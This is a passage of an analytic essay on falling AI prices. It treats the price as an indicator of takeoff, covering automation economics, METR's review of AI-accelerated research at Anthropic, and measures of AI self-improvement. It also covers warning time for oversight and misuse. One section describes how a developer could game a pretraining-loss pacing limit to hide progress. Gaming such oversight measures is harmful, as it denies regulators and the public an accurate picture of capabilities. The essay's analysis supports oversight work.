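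Their other reason, that general models lack private data, still partly holds. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones. A current model could compare a photo with a catalogue, but someone at the firm still has to compile the catalogue and connect the model's answers to the ordering system. Selling a shared service also takes time. Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blog's figure that vendors of business software close as few as 20% of deals.

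The same MIT group has since dropped the assumption that a firm automates either all of a task or none of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that automating only part of a task is often cheapest, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. Firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The two models define automation differently, so the drop from 23% isn't a trend.

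Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last, but their cost curve describes firms that pay to train a model for their own task. When a developer improves a model that millions of customers share, each customer pays only a small part of the cost of the extra accuracy. Li and colleagues themselves find that shared services make more tasks worth automating and leave less of each task to people.

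### Context, liability, trust and missing abilities

Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer needs a phone call before an invoice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds signs that this knowledge protects workers. In US payroll records, employment of young workers has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. This pattern is consistent with machines lacking context, although other differences between these occupations could also produce it.

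Liability can cost more than the machine. A $50,000 error that happens once in 1,000 tasks adds an average of $50 to the cost of each task, about fourteen times the $3.60 price of an attempt in the programming example. People make such errors too, but firms already have insurance and procedures for human errors. Where the law requires a licensed professional to approve the work, the firm also pays for that person's time, however cheap the model becomes. Svanberg and colleagues include none of these costs, so their 23% may be too high for fields such as medicine. They do account for strict accuracy requirements, which exceed 95% for about 40% of their vision tasks.

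Trust is harder to measure. Roytburg reports that just 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, although open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Many firms would use open-weight models if price and test scores were all that mattered. Distrust of unfamiliar suppliers may be one reason so few do, and convenience may be another. The figure is a share of firms, not of tokens, so these models' share of total use could be higher. Managers and staff can also resist a system their firm has already bought. Svanberg and colleagues cite older research on organizational inertia and worker resistance.

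Finally, most jobs include tasks that machines can't yet do. Vision tasks make up 2% to 30% of any occupation in Svanberg and colleagues' data, so a perfect vision system would still leave most of each job to a person. The value of automating one part depends on how much the rest costs.

### When the other inputs stay expensive

Suppose a consulting report costs $1,000, with $500 for drafting and $500 for meetings and site visits. If the price of drafting falls 13-fold, drafting costs $38 and the report costs $538, a saving of 46%. After another 13-fold fall, drafting costs $3 and the report costs $503, a further saving of less than 7%. Drafting has gone from half of the total cost to under 1%.

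Economists call inputs like these complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In the consulting example σ is 0, because each report needs fixed amounts of both inputs, whatever their prices. Whenever σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automated goods become so cheap that their share of the economy levels off at about a third, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as the number of tasks they do shrinks toward zero. The result extends the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of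 the economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they hold back output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 0.9%. Doing the same for work that accounts for a third of GDP, or roughly half of what workers earn, would raise output by about 19% (they give 18%).

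These gains are small partly because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. It leaves idle the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s):

| Share of GDP automated | Gain with other work fixed | Gain if freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
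| 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| One-third | 19% | 78% |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |

The last column is an upper limit because a displaced programmer may not become a good electrician. But it shows that the size of the bottleneck depends heavily on whether people can retrain.

The history of computing offers some support for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that today's desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, although their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers' share of US business income also fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, as Jones and Tonetti would expect when a complement gets cheaper.

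They also estimate that at least 87% of US productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but the set of automated tasks had stayed the same. The estimate relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks were automated and when, and it drops to 57% if σ is 0.1. Even so, it suggests that most past growth came from automating more tasks, which the fixed-level price doesn't track.

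### Could broad automation remove the bottlenecks?

Weak links hold back growth only until they are removed. The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If the broad pattern since 1950 continues, incomes in 2060 are just 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060, once no task needs a person.

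In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model still makes bottlenecks too persistent. The model assumes that new ideas raise productivity in a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas developers would concentrate on the tasks that limit output. In the consulting example, once drafting is 7% of the cost, the other 93% is a much better target. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment rather than population. If they could do the remaining human tasks, the slow growth of human labor would matter much less. He has not built this into a full model, which he admits is far harder than suggesting extensions.

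Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner.

Both objections depend on AI that can do nearly everything, including physical work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. Cheaper text and code won't remove those bottlenecks directly, though they may speed up research on robots. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that even in office work, computers invert matrices almost instantly but people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring some dangers sooner, because an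 attacker needs to break only one link.

### Why bills rise when prices fall

Lower prices can raise total spending on AI, because buyers find more uses for it. This is the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the price cut. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand. For a price that falls from P₁ to P₂ while use rises from Q₁ to Q₂, it is

elasticity = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₁/P₂).

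Spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Token data from 2025 and 2026 give these rough values:

| Data | Token use | Average price | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, January 2025 to April 2026 | 11-fold | −46% | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Ramp, August and September 2026 | Rising | Falling | Flat | About 1 |
| EconoTimes, October to November 2026 | +79% | −39% | +8% | 1.2 |

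The elasticity of 3.9 almost certainly overstates how strongly buyers respond to price, because models also improved during those 15 months and firms learned to use them. If token use would have grown fivefold at constant prices, the price cut accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.2, and the elasticity is 1.3. If it would have grown more than sixfold, the elasticity is below 1.

Agents can distort the calculation even when no posted price changes. Suppose a firm buys a million tokens for $1, then starts using an agent that also rereads nine million stored tokens at 10 cents per million. The firm now pays $1.90 for ten times as many tokens, so its average price falls to 19 cents per million, and the formula gives an elasticity of 1.4.

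Fixed budgets may explain why recent elasticities are close to 1, since a firm that spends a fixed amount buys twice as many tokens when the price halves. Roytburg reports that the top 1% of AI spenders among firms on Ramp cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, to about $7,200 a month. Some companies now steer employees to cheaper models by default, and the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. An elasticity of about 1 is a reasonable assumption for late 2026, but the data don't rule out a considerably lower one.

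A rising bill is therefore weak evidence about prices, and flat spending can mislead too. Phillips describes two months in which businesses' spending on tokens stalled, which worries investors, but use of the models kept growing. To find out whether AI is getting more expensive, a firm has to divide its bill by the number of tasks completed.

The rebound can also protect jobs. In the consulting example, automating the drafting removes half of the human work in each report if both halves pay the same hourly wage. The price of a report falls 46%. If clients then order more than twice as many reports, which requires an elasticity of about 1.1, the firm needs more human hours than before. But the work is different, so people who could only draft may still lose their jobs.

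### Decades of diffusion or drop-in workers?

People disagree about how long these obstacles will last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. On this view AI will spread like earlier technologies, as organizations slowly adapt to it.

Others expect AI systems that could join a firm much as a new employee does. A report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls these "drop-in remote workers". Supporters of this view point out that skilled immigrants start useful work soon after they arrive, without waiting for the economy to reorganize around them. An AI with the same abilities could read the firm's documents, ask questions and learn on the job. If today's models have replaced few people, these supporters say, it is because the models can't yet do whole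 jobs.

People have taken up AI quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use it, and Epoch AI reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But neither figure measures how much work AI has taken over, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day may still do the whole job.

Employment data come closer to testing the two views. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and found no sign of widespread job losses. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

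Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK.

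Employment among young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while it is flat or rising where people use AI mostly to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't naturally explain that difference, so it is some of the better evidence that AI contributed to the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

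If AI caused even half of the gap, it changed hiring for one group within four years, which is fast for a new technology. This is consistent with Narayanan's timescale of decades, which refers to transformative effects on the whole economy. Those who expect drop-in workers could also still be right, even though employment of experienced workers has held steady, because none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for a human employee. A better test will come in occupations where models meet that standard at a price well below the wage. If employers there keep hiring for years, the main obstacle is slow adaptation, but if hiring falls within months, even for experienced workers, the main obstacle was the models' limited abilities.

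## Testing the price as an indicator of AI takeoff

A falling price matters for takeoff because it determines how much machine labor a budget can buy:

worker-years = budget / (price per human-equivalent hour × 2,000)

A human-equivalent hour is work that would take a skilled person an hour, and 2,000 hours make a full-time year. At $10 per human-equivalent hour, $1 billion buys 50,000 worker-years. After the price falls 13-fold, to 77 cents, the same $1 billion buys 650,000.

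People still have to check the output. If checking each hour of machine work takes a person 15 minutes, as in the earlier programming example, 50,000 worker-years of machine labor need 12,500 full-time checkers, and 650,000 worker-years need 162,500. Usable labor grows as fast as the price falls only where machines can also do the checking.

The number of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Because agents can work around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The number of agents depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion copies of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is unclear whether there would be demand for that many agents.

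At $10 an hour, a year's work from the equivalent of 140 million employees would cost $2.8 trillion, so buyers' budgets would probably limit use before the supply of chips did. At 77 cents an hour, the same work would cost about $215 billion, and the supply of chips could become the tighter limit.

Once chips limit how many agents can run, how a price cut affects the labor supply depends on what caused it. If a seller accepts a thinner markup, its customers pay less, but its chips run no more agents than before. More efficient software lets the same chips run more agents. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, and software accounted for a factor of 3.2. The labor supply from a fixed stock of chips would therefore grow 3.2-fold a year. The stock is growing too. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* notes that companies can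 double the number of AI chips in a year, which nobody can do with the human population.

Counts of agents can also hide differences in speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would have as much thinking time as 50 million people. But the same total thinking time can produce different output, because one fast worker can finish a long chain of dependent steps much sooner than fifty slow ones.

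### The feedback loop

Some of this labor can go into AI research. If the AI systems doing that research find more efficient ways to run models, their labor becomes cheaper still, and the same budget buys more of it. Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff describes this loop in terms of computing power. In the model, training computation and better methods together determine what an AI can do. Companies then use their chips to run copies of the AI, which help improve both chips and methods.

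Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI adds research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort makes AI more capable. A simple formula shows when such a loop speeds up. Let *r* be the log rate at which better software lowers the price:

r = c × L^α × K^(1−α) / A^β

*L* is research labor, *K* is the computation available for experiments, *A* is the efficiency reached so far, and *c* is a constant. α is the weight of labor in research, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, so *r* is proportional to A^(α−β). The price decline accelerates if α is greater than β and slows if α is smaller.

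Suppose α is 0.5 and efficiency doubles. The number of AI researchers also doubles, which raises research effort by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If the next gain is 1.3 times as hard to find, the rate of decline rises by 9%. If it is 1.6 times as hard, the rate of decline falls by 12%. Whether the decline speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how much harder the next gain is to find, which nobody has measured well. The formula also assumes that the AI researchers get cheaper but not more capable. More capable researchers would strengthen the loop.

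Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to work backward from a report that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Growth in training computation hadn't sped up, so the whole acceleration had to come from better methods. That means methods were improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments matter equally, this takes four to nine times as much labor, or about ten times after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

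If the price falls 13-fold a year, a fixed budget buys ten times as much machine labor after about eleven months. Cotra has a different tenfold gain in mind, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched that gain by hiring any number of people. Dividing a budget by a price gives only the number of workers, so it probably overstates how much cheaper machine labor speeds up research.

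The main objection to the feedback loop is that experiments need chips, which cheaper labor doesn't supply. In the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' spending. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires computation, and that chip production or the power grid may limit progress.

The strength of the objection depends on how easily labor can replace computation. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3 for the economy as a whole. If the same value held in AI research, and labor and computation each made up half of its costs, even unlimited labor would raise research effort by only 35%. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out bottlenecks this strong. He still considers it plausible that computation will become a bottleneck later, particularly if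 many new methods work only in larger training runs. Overall, he thinks a self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but is far from inevitable. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to speed up progress by a factor of two to three.

### What a takeoff should do to the price

A price that falls 13-fold every year is falling fast, but its log rate of decline is constant. Such a trend could continue through a gradual takeoff, with no feedback strong enough to change the pace. The sign of a fast takeoff would be a log rate that keeps rising. The table shows how much the price falls each year on four paths that start the same way:

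| Path of the log rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Stays the same | 13-fold | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Rises 1.4 times once, then stays the same | 13-fold | 36-fold | 36-fold |
| Rises 1.4 times every year | 13-fold | 36-fold | 152-fold |

An analyst can't tell a single improvement from a continuing acceleration until the third year. Quarterly data would help if prices fell smoothly, but they tend to fall in steps.

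A takeoff could also stop the price from falling. If an hour of chip time became worth more to a developer for its own research than for serving customers, the developer might sell less of it, and chip rents and token prices would rise. The developer might also keep its best model to itself. A flat price is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff unless the analyst also knows how much computing power developers keep for their own use.

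### The speed-up METR reported at Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free tokens.

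The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges more broadly that models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

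How much of this is due to AI is much less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR thought other factors had contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up. In informal polls, some staff put the effect of AI as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had answered quickly. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks by themselves.

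Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

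*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company's rate jumped once, so Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the rate need not rise again.

Other readings fall in between. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that METR's data also fit a one-time jump with the Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could show just a jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. All of these accounts are based on a small number of models. The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, but the case that AI research is speeding itself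 up depends largely on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Google DeepMind has made differing statements about whether AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been referring to gains more recent than the October data, or using a looser standard for what counts as a speed-up.

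### Did prices register the speed-up?

If the price of a fixed level had responded in proportion, the 13-fold yearly fall would have become 131-fold at METR's factor of 1.9, or 36-fold at the factor of 1.4 for all developers. The quarterly fall would have increased from 47% to 70% or 59%, respectively. Changes that large should be visible in a good series.

Published data don't show whether the 13-fold rate has been steady, because it is a three-year average. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 5- to 10-fold for an earlier period, but they used different tests and methods, so the difference may not reflect a change in pace. Individual series are too noisy to settle the question. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the confidence interval for the yearly fall in price ran from 4-fold to 400-fold, which is wide enough to contain a doubling of the log rate from 13-fold to 169-fold.

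A price index can also seem to accelerate because the capability levels in it are newer. Prices fall about 75-fold a year for a newly reached score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An index that gives equal weight to one new level and one two-year-old level falls about 19-fold a year. If the analyst replaces the old level with another new one, the index falls about 75-fold a year, even though the market has not changed. A fair test would compare levels of the same age, for example by measuring how far prices fell in the first six months for scores first reached in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

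The existing evidence shows no price response during the speed-up. Zhu's market-wide index was flat from January to July 2026, and the price of a fixed score on FrontierMath barely moved before dropping sharply in the middle of the year. The later falls could be a delayed result of faster research, but they coincided with a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the available price data can't separate the two possible causes.

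We would expect a delay because AECI covers Anthropic's strongest models, including unreleased ones, while the fixed-level price follows the cheapest system from any seller. Anthropic's new methods can lower that price only if Anthropic sells a cheap model that uses them or if rivals learn to do the same. The 1.4 figure for all developers may therefore be a better guide to how prices should eventually change.

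### What the price leaves out

Unreleased models have no price, however much work they do inside the company that built them. This is a serious gap for an indicator of takeoff, because developers can use their strongest models for research before anyone else can buy them.

Even for released models, the price of an old capability level may not reflect the change that matters. Davidson says research labor at Anthropic grew quickly because a moderate increase in capability made AI much more useful to researchers. A company could get ten times as much effective labor from a better model while the price of last year's performance stayed the same. Epoch AI used its new benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether frontier AI can automate AI research, and reports that the answer is "not yet". The capability level most relevant to takeoff therefore doesn't have a price to track yet.

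Pricing decisions also add noise. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in one day, a drop that would take seven and a half months at the average rate of decline. An analyst looking for an acceleration would need to remove cuts like this from the data, or at least check whether open-weight models running on rented chips also got cheaper.

These weaknesses matter most when the price is used to judge how capable the best systems are. The price is more useful for judging how many people can afford an existing capability. An acceleration that stayed inside one company might never affect the price, but one that spread through the market eventually should.

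### Time horizons

METR's time horizons track the best public models more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. They previously doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, so they now double almost twice as often. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

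The similarity to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic is probably a coincidence, since the faster growth in horizons began earlier. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* already estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. The November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

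Time horizons showed that change publicly, which no price series has clearly done. But individual horizon estimates are very noisy. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left little evidence of where its limit was. The same problem will recur whenever models outgrow the tasks.

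Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment by METR. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, so horizons could keep growing while models improve more slowly at the parts of research that need judgment. A developer could also train its models on similar tasks, though METR can make this harder by adding tasks that nobody outside METR has seen.

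### Measures from inside the companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. The first is close to the start of the feedback loop, so it could rise well before any product got cheaper. The second tracks whether people are keeping up, and the third would help interpret a flat price.

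Choosing what to count is difficult. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the median of 130 research staff estimated that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller. A speed test is harder to inflate. Claude Opus 4 made a small training program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, but the test covers only one well-defined kind of work.

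Companies also choose what to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little statistically, but it can matter a great deal when a company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

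Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its internal risk teams have. That would make its measures much more credible, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can reveal progress before a developer has a finished product. Pachocki wants developers to use it, along with other measurements, to set shared limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

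In OpenAI's data, the faster decline begins in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. This could serve as a good early signal for people inside the company, but the public didn't get it until late November, about nine months later, when Pachocki published the figures. OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase, which keeps the test consistent but prevents outsiders from repeating it. Anthropic also uses its own code, so only the two companies' trends can be compared, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

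Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim but sees three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through their choice of training data or test format, and a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

A company that wanted to hide progress could make its loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its measured error would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones are possible, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party administers it. They worry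 more that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and could make very fast progress if it were lifted.

Revenue is easier to track than price, but it can mislead as an indicator of takeoff. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on both price and use, so a steep price cut can hide rapid growth in the amount of work AI does.

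| Indicator | Lead time | Public availability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-level price | Short; begins when someone sells the capability | High | Sellers must honor the price, but benchmark scores can leak or be tuned |
| METR's time horizons | Moderate; begins when METR can test a model | High for public models | Moderate; new private tasks help |
| Share of research done by AI | Potentially long | Low; companies choose what to release | Weak without outside access |
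| Pretraining loss | Potentially long | Low; OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026 | Weak without auditors |
| Revenue | Short | Moderate | Companies can count sales differently |

The fixed-level price has one advantage over the internal measures: anyone can test it by paying for a model, giving it new tasks and checking whether the advertised price buys the stated performance. To detect a takeoff in progress, though, an analyst should start with time horizons and independently audited figures from inside the companies, then use prices to see how quickly the new capability becomes affordable to everyone else.

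## Estimating the warning time for oversight

A new capability often starts out too expensive for wide use, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare. This warning time runs from the first sign of the capability until it is cheap and widely available. A price trend gives a rough estimate of this time.

### From a rate of decline to a number of years

If a task first costs P₀ and its price falls by a factor of *F* a year, the price after *t* years is P₀/Fᵗ. Use becomes widespread once the price reaches some lower level, P₁. Setting P₀/Fᵗ equal to P₁ and solving for *t* gives

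years of warning = ln(P₀/P₁) / ln F.

A fall from $10,000 to $10 a task is a factor of 1,000, and ln 1,000 is 6.91. Dividing by the log rate of decline, ln *F*, gives very different answers for the rates in earlier sections:

| Rate of decline | Factor per year | ln F | Years from $10,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye's average for the cheapest system | 13 | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| Low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 5 | 1.61 | 4.3 |
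| A 70% annual fall, close to Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index | 3.3 | 1.20 | 5.7 |
| Zhu's market-wide hedonic index | 1.67 | 0.51 | 13.5 |

For misuse, the warning time should be estimated from how fast the price of the cheapest available system falls. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one system that works and can switch to it the day it appears. Ordinary firms change suppliers slowly, so a market index is a better guide to how soon they will find a capability affordable. Even for them, the 13.5 years implied by Zhu's index is probably too long, because the index includes models that a careful buyer would avoid. The confidence interval for Zhu's rate gives a range of 8 to 63 years.

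The price at which use becomes widespread is a judgment, and nobody has measured it for most capabilities. Errors in this price matter less because the warning time depends on its logarithm. If the true price is $1 instead of $10, the warning time is only 0.9 years longer when prices fall 13-fold a year, but 4.5 years longer at Zhu's rate.

Prices can fall faster than the estimate predicts, as two examples from earlier sections show. The price of scoring about 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell 400-fold in eleven months, which would have taken 2.3 years at 13-fold a year. The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond took about 18 months instead of the predicted 2.6 years. Both falls were unusually fast, but anyone preparing for misuse has to plan for such cases as well as the average.

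### When the decline starts fast and slows

Part of the error comes from using one rate throughout, although the price of a newly reached score falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye's rates of 66% a quarter at the start and 32% two years later are yearly log rates of 4.32 and 1.54. If the log rate declines in a straight line between the two, the total fall in log price over the first two years is

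4.32t − 0.69t².

Setting this equal to ln 100, or 4.61, gives 1.4 years for the first 100-fold fall. The constant 13-fold rate gives 1.8 years. The table extends the comparison, assuming that the rate stays at 32% a quarter after the second year:

| Fall in price | Constant 13-fold rate | Rate that slows |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
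| 10,000-fold | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

The average rate therefore overstates the warning time for a capability whose price must fall only 10-fold or 100-fold. It makes no difference for a 1,000-fold fall, and it understates the warning time for larger falls.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

A regulator also needs to know who will have the capability during the warning time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyze this for the cost of training. They combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, the performance a developer gets for a given investment in computation. When it improves, two things happen:

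- *Access effect.* A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- *Performance effect.* A given investment buys higher performance, so the largest spenders move further ahead.

If efficiency improves sixfold, a model that cost $600 million to train now costs $100 million. A developer that still spends $600 million gets a model that would previously have cost $3.6 billion. The access effect can be much larger than sixfold. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

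Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Overseeing a few companies can therefore address the most severe risks for a while. The researchers use the term "critical period" for the time before a capability reaches malicious or irresponsible users.

There are exceptions. A developer that tests its model poorly may not learn what the model can do until outsiders have it. A developer that publishes the model's parameters ends the critical period immediately. Some dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology, may never need a large budget. Training an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

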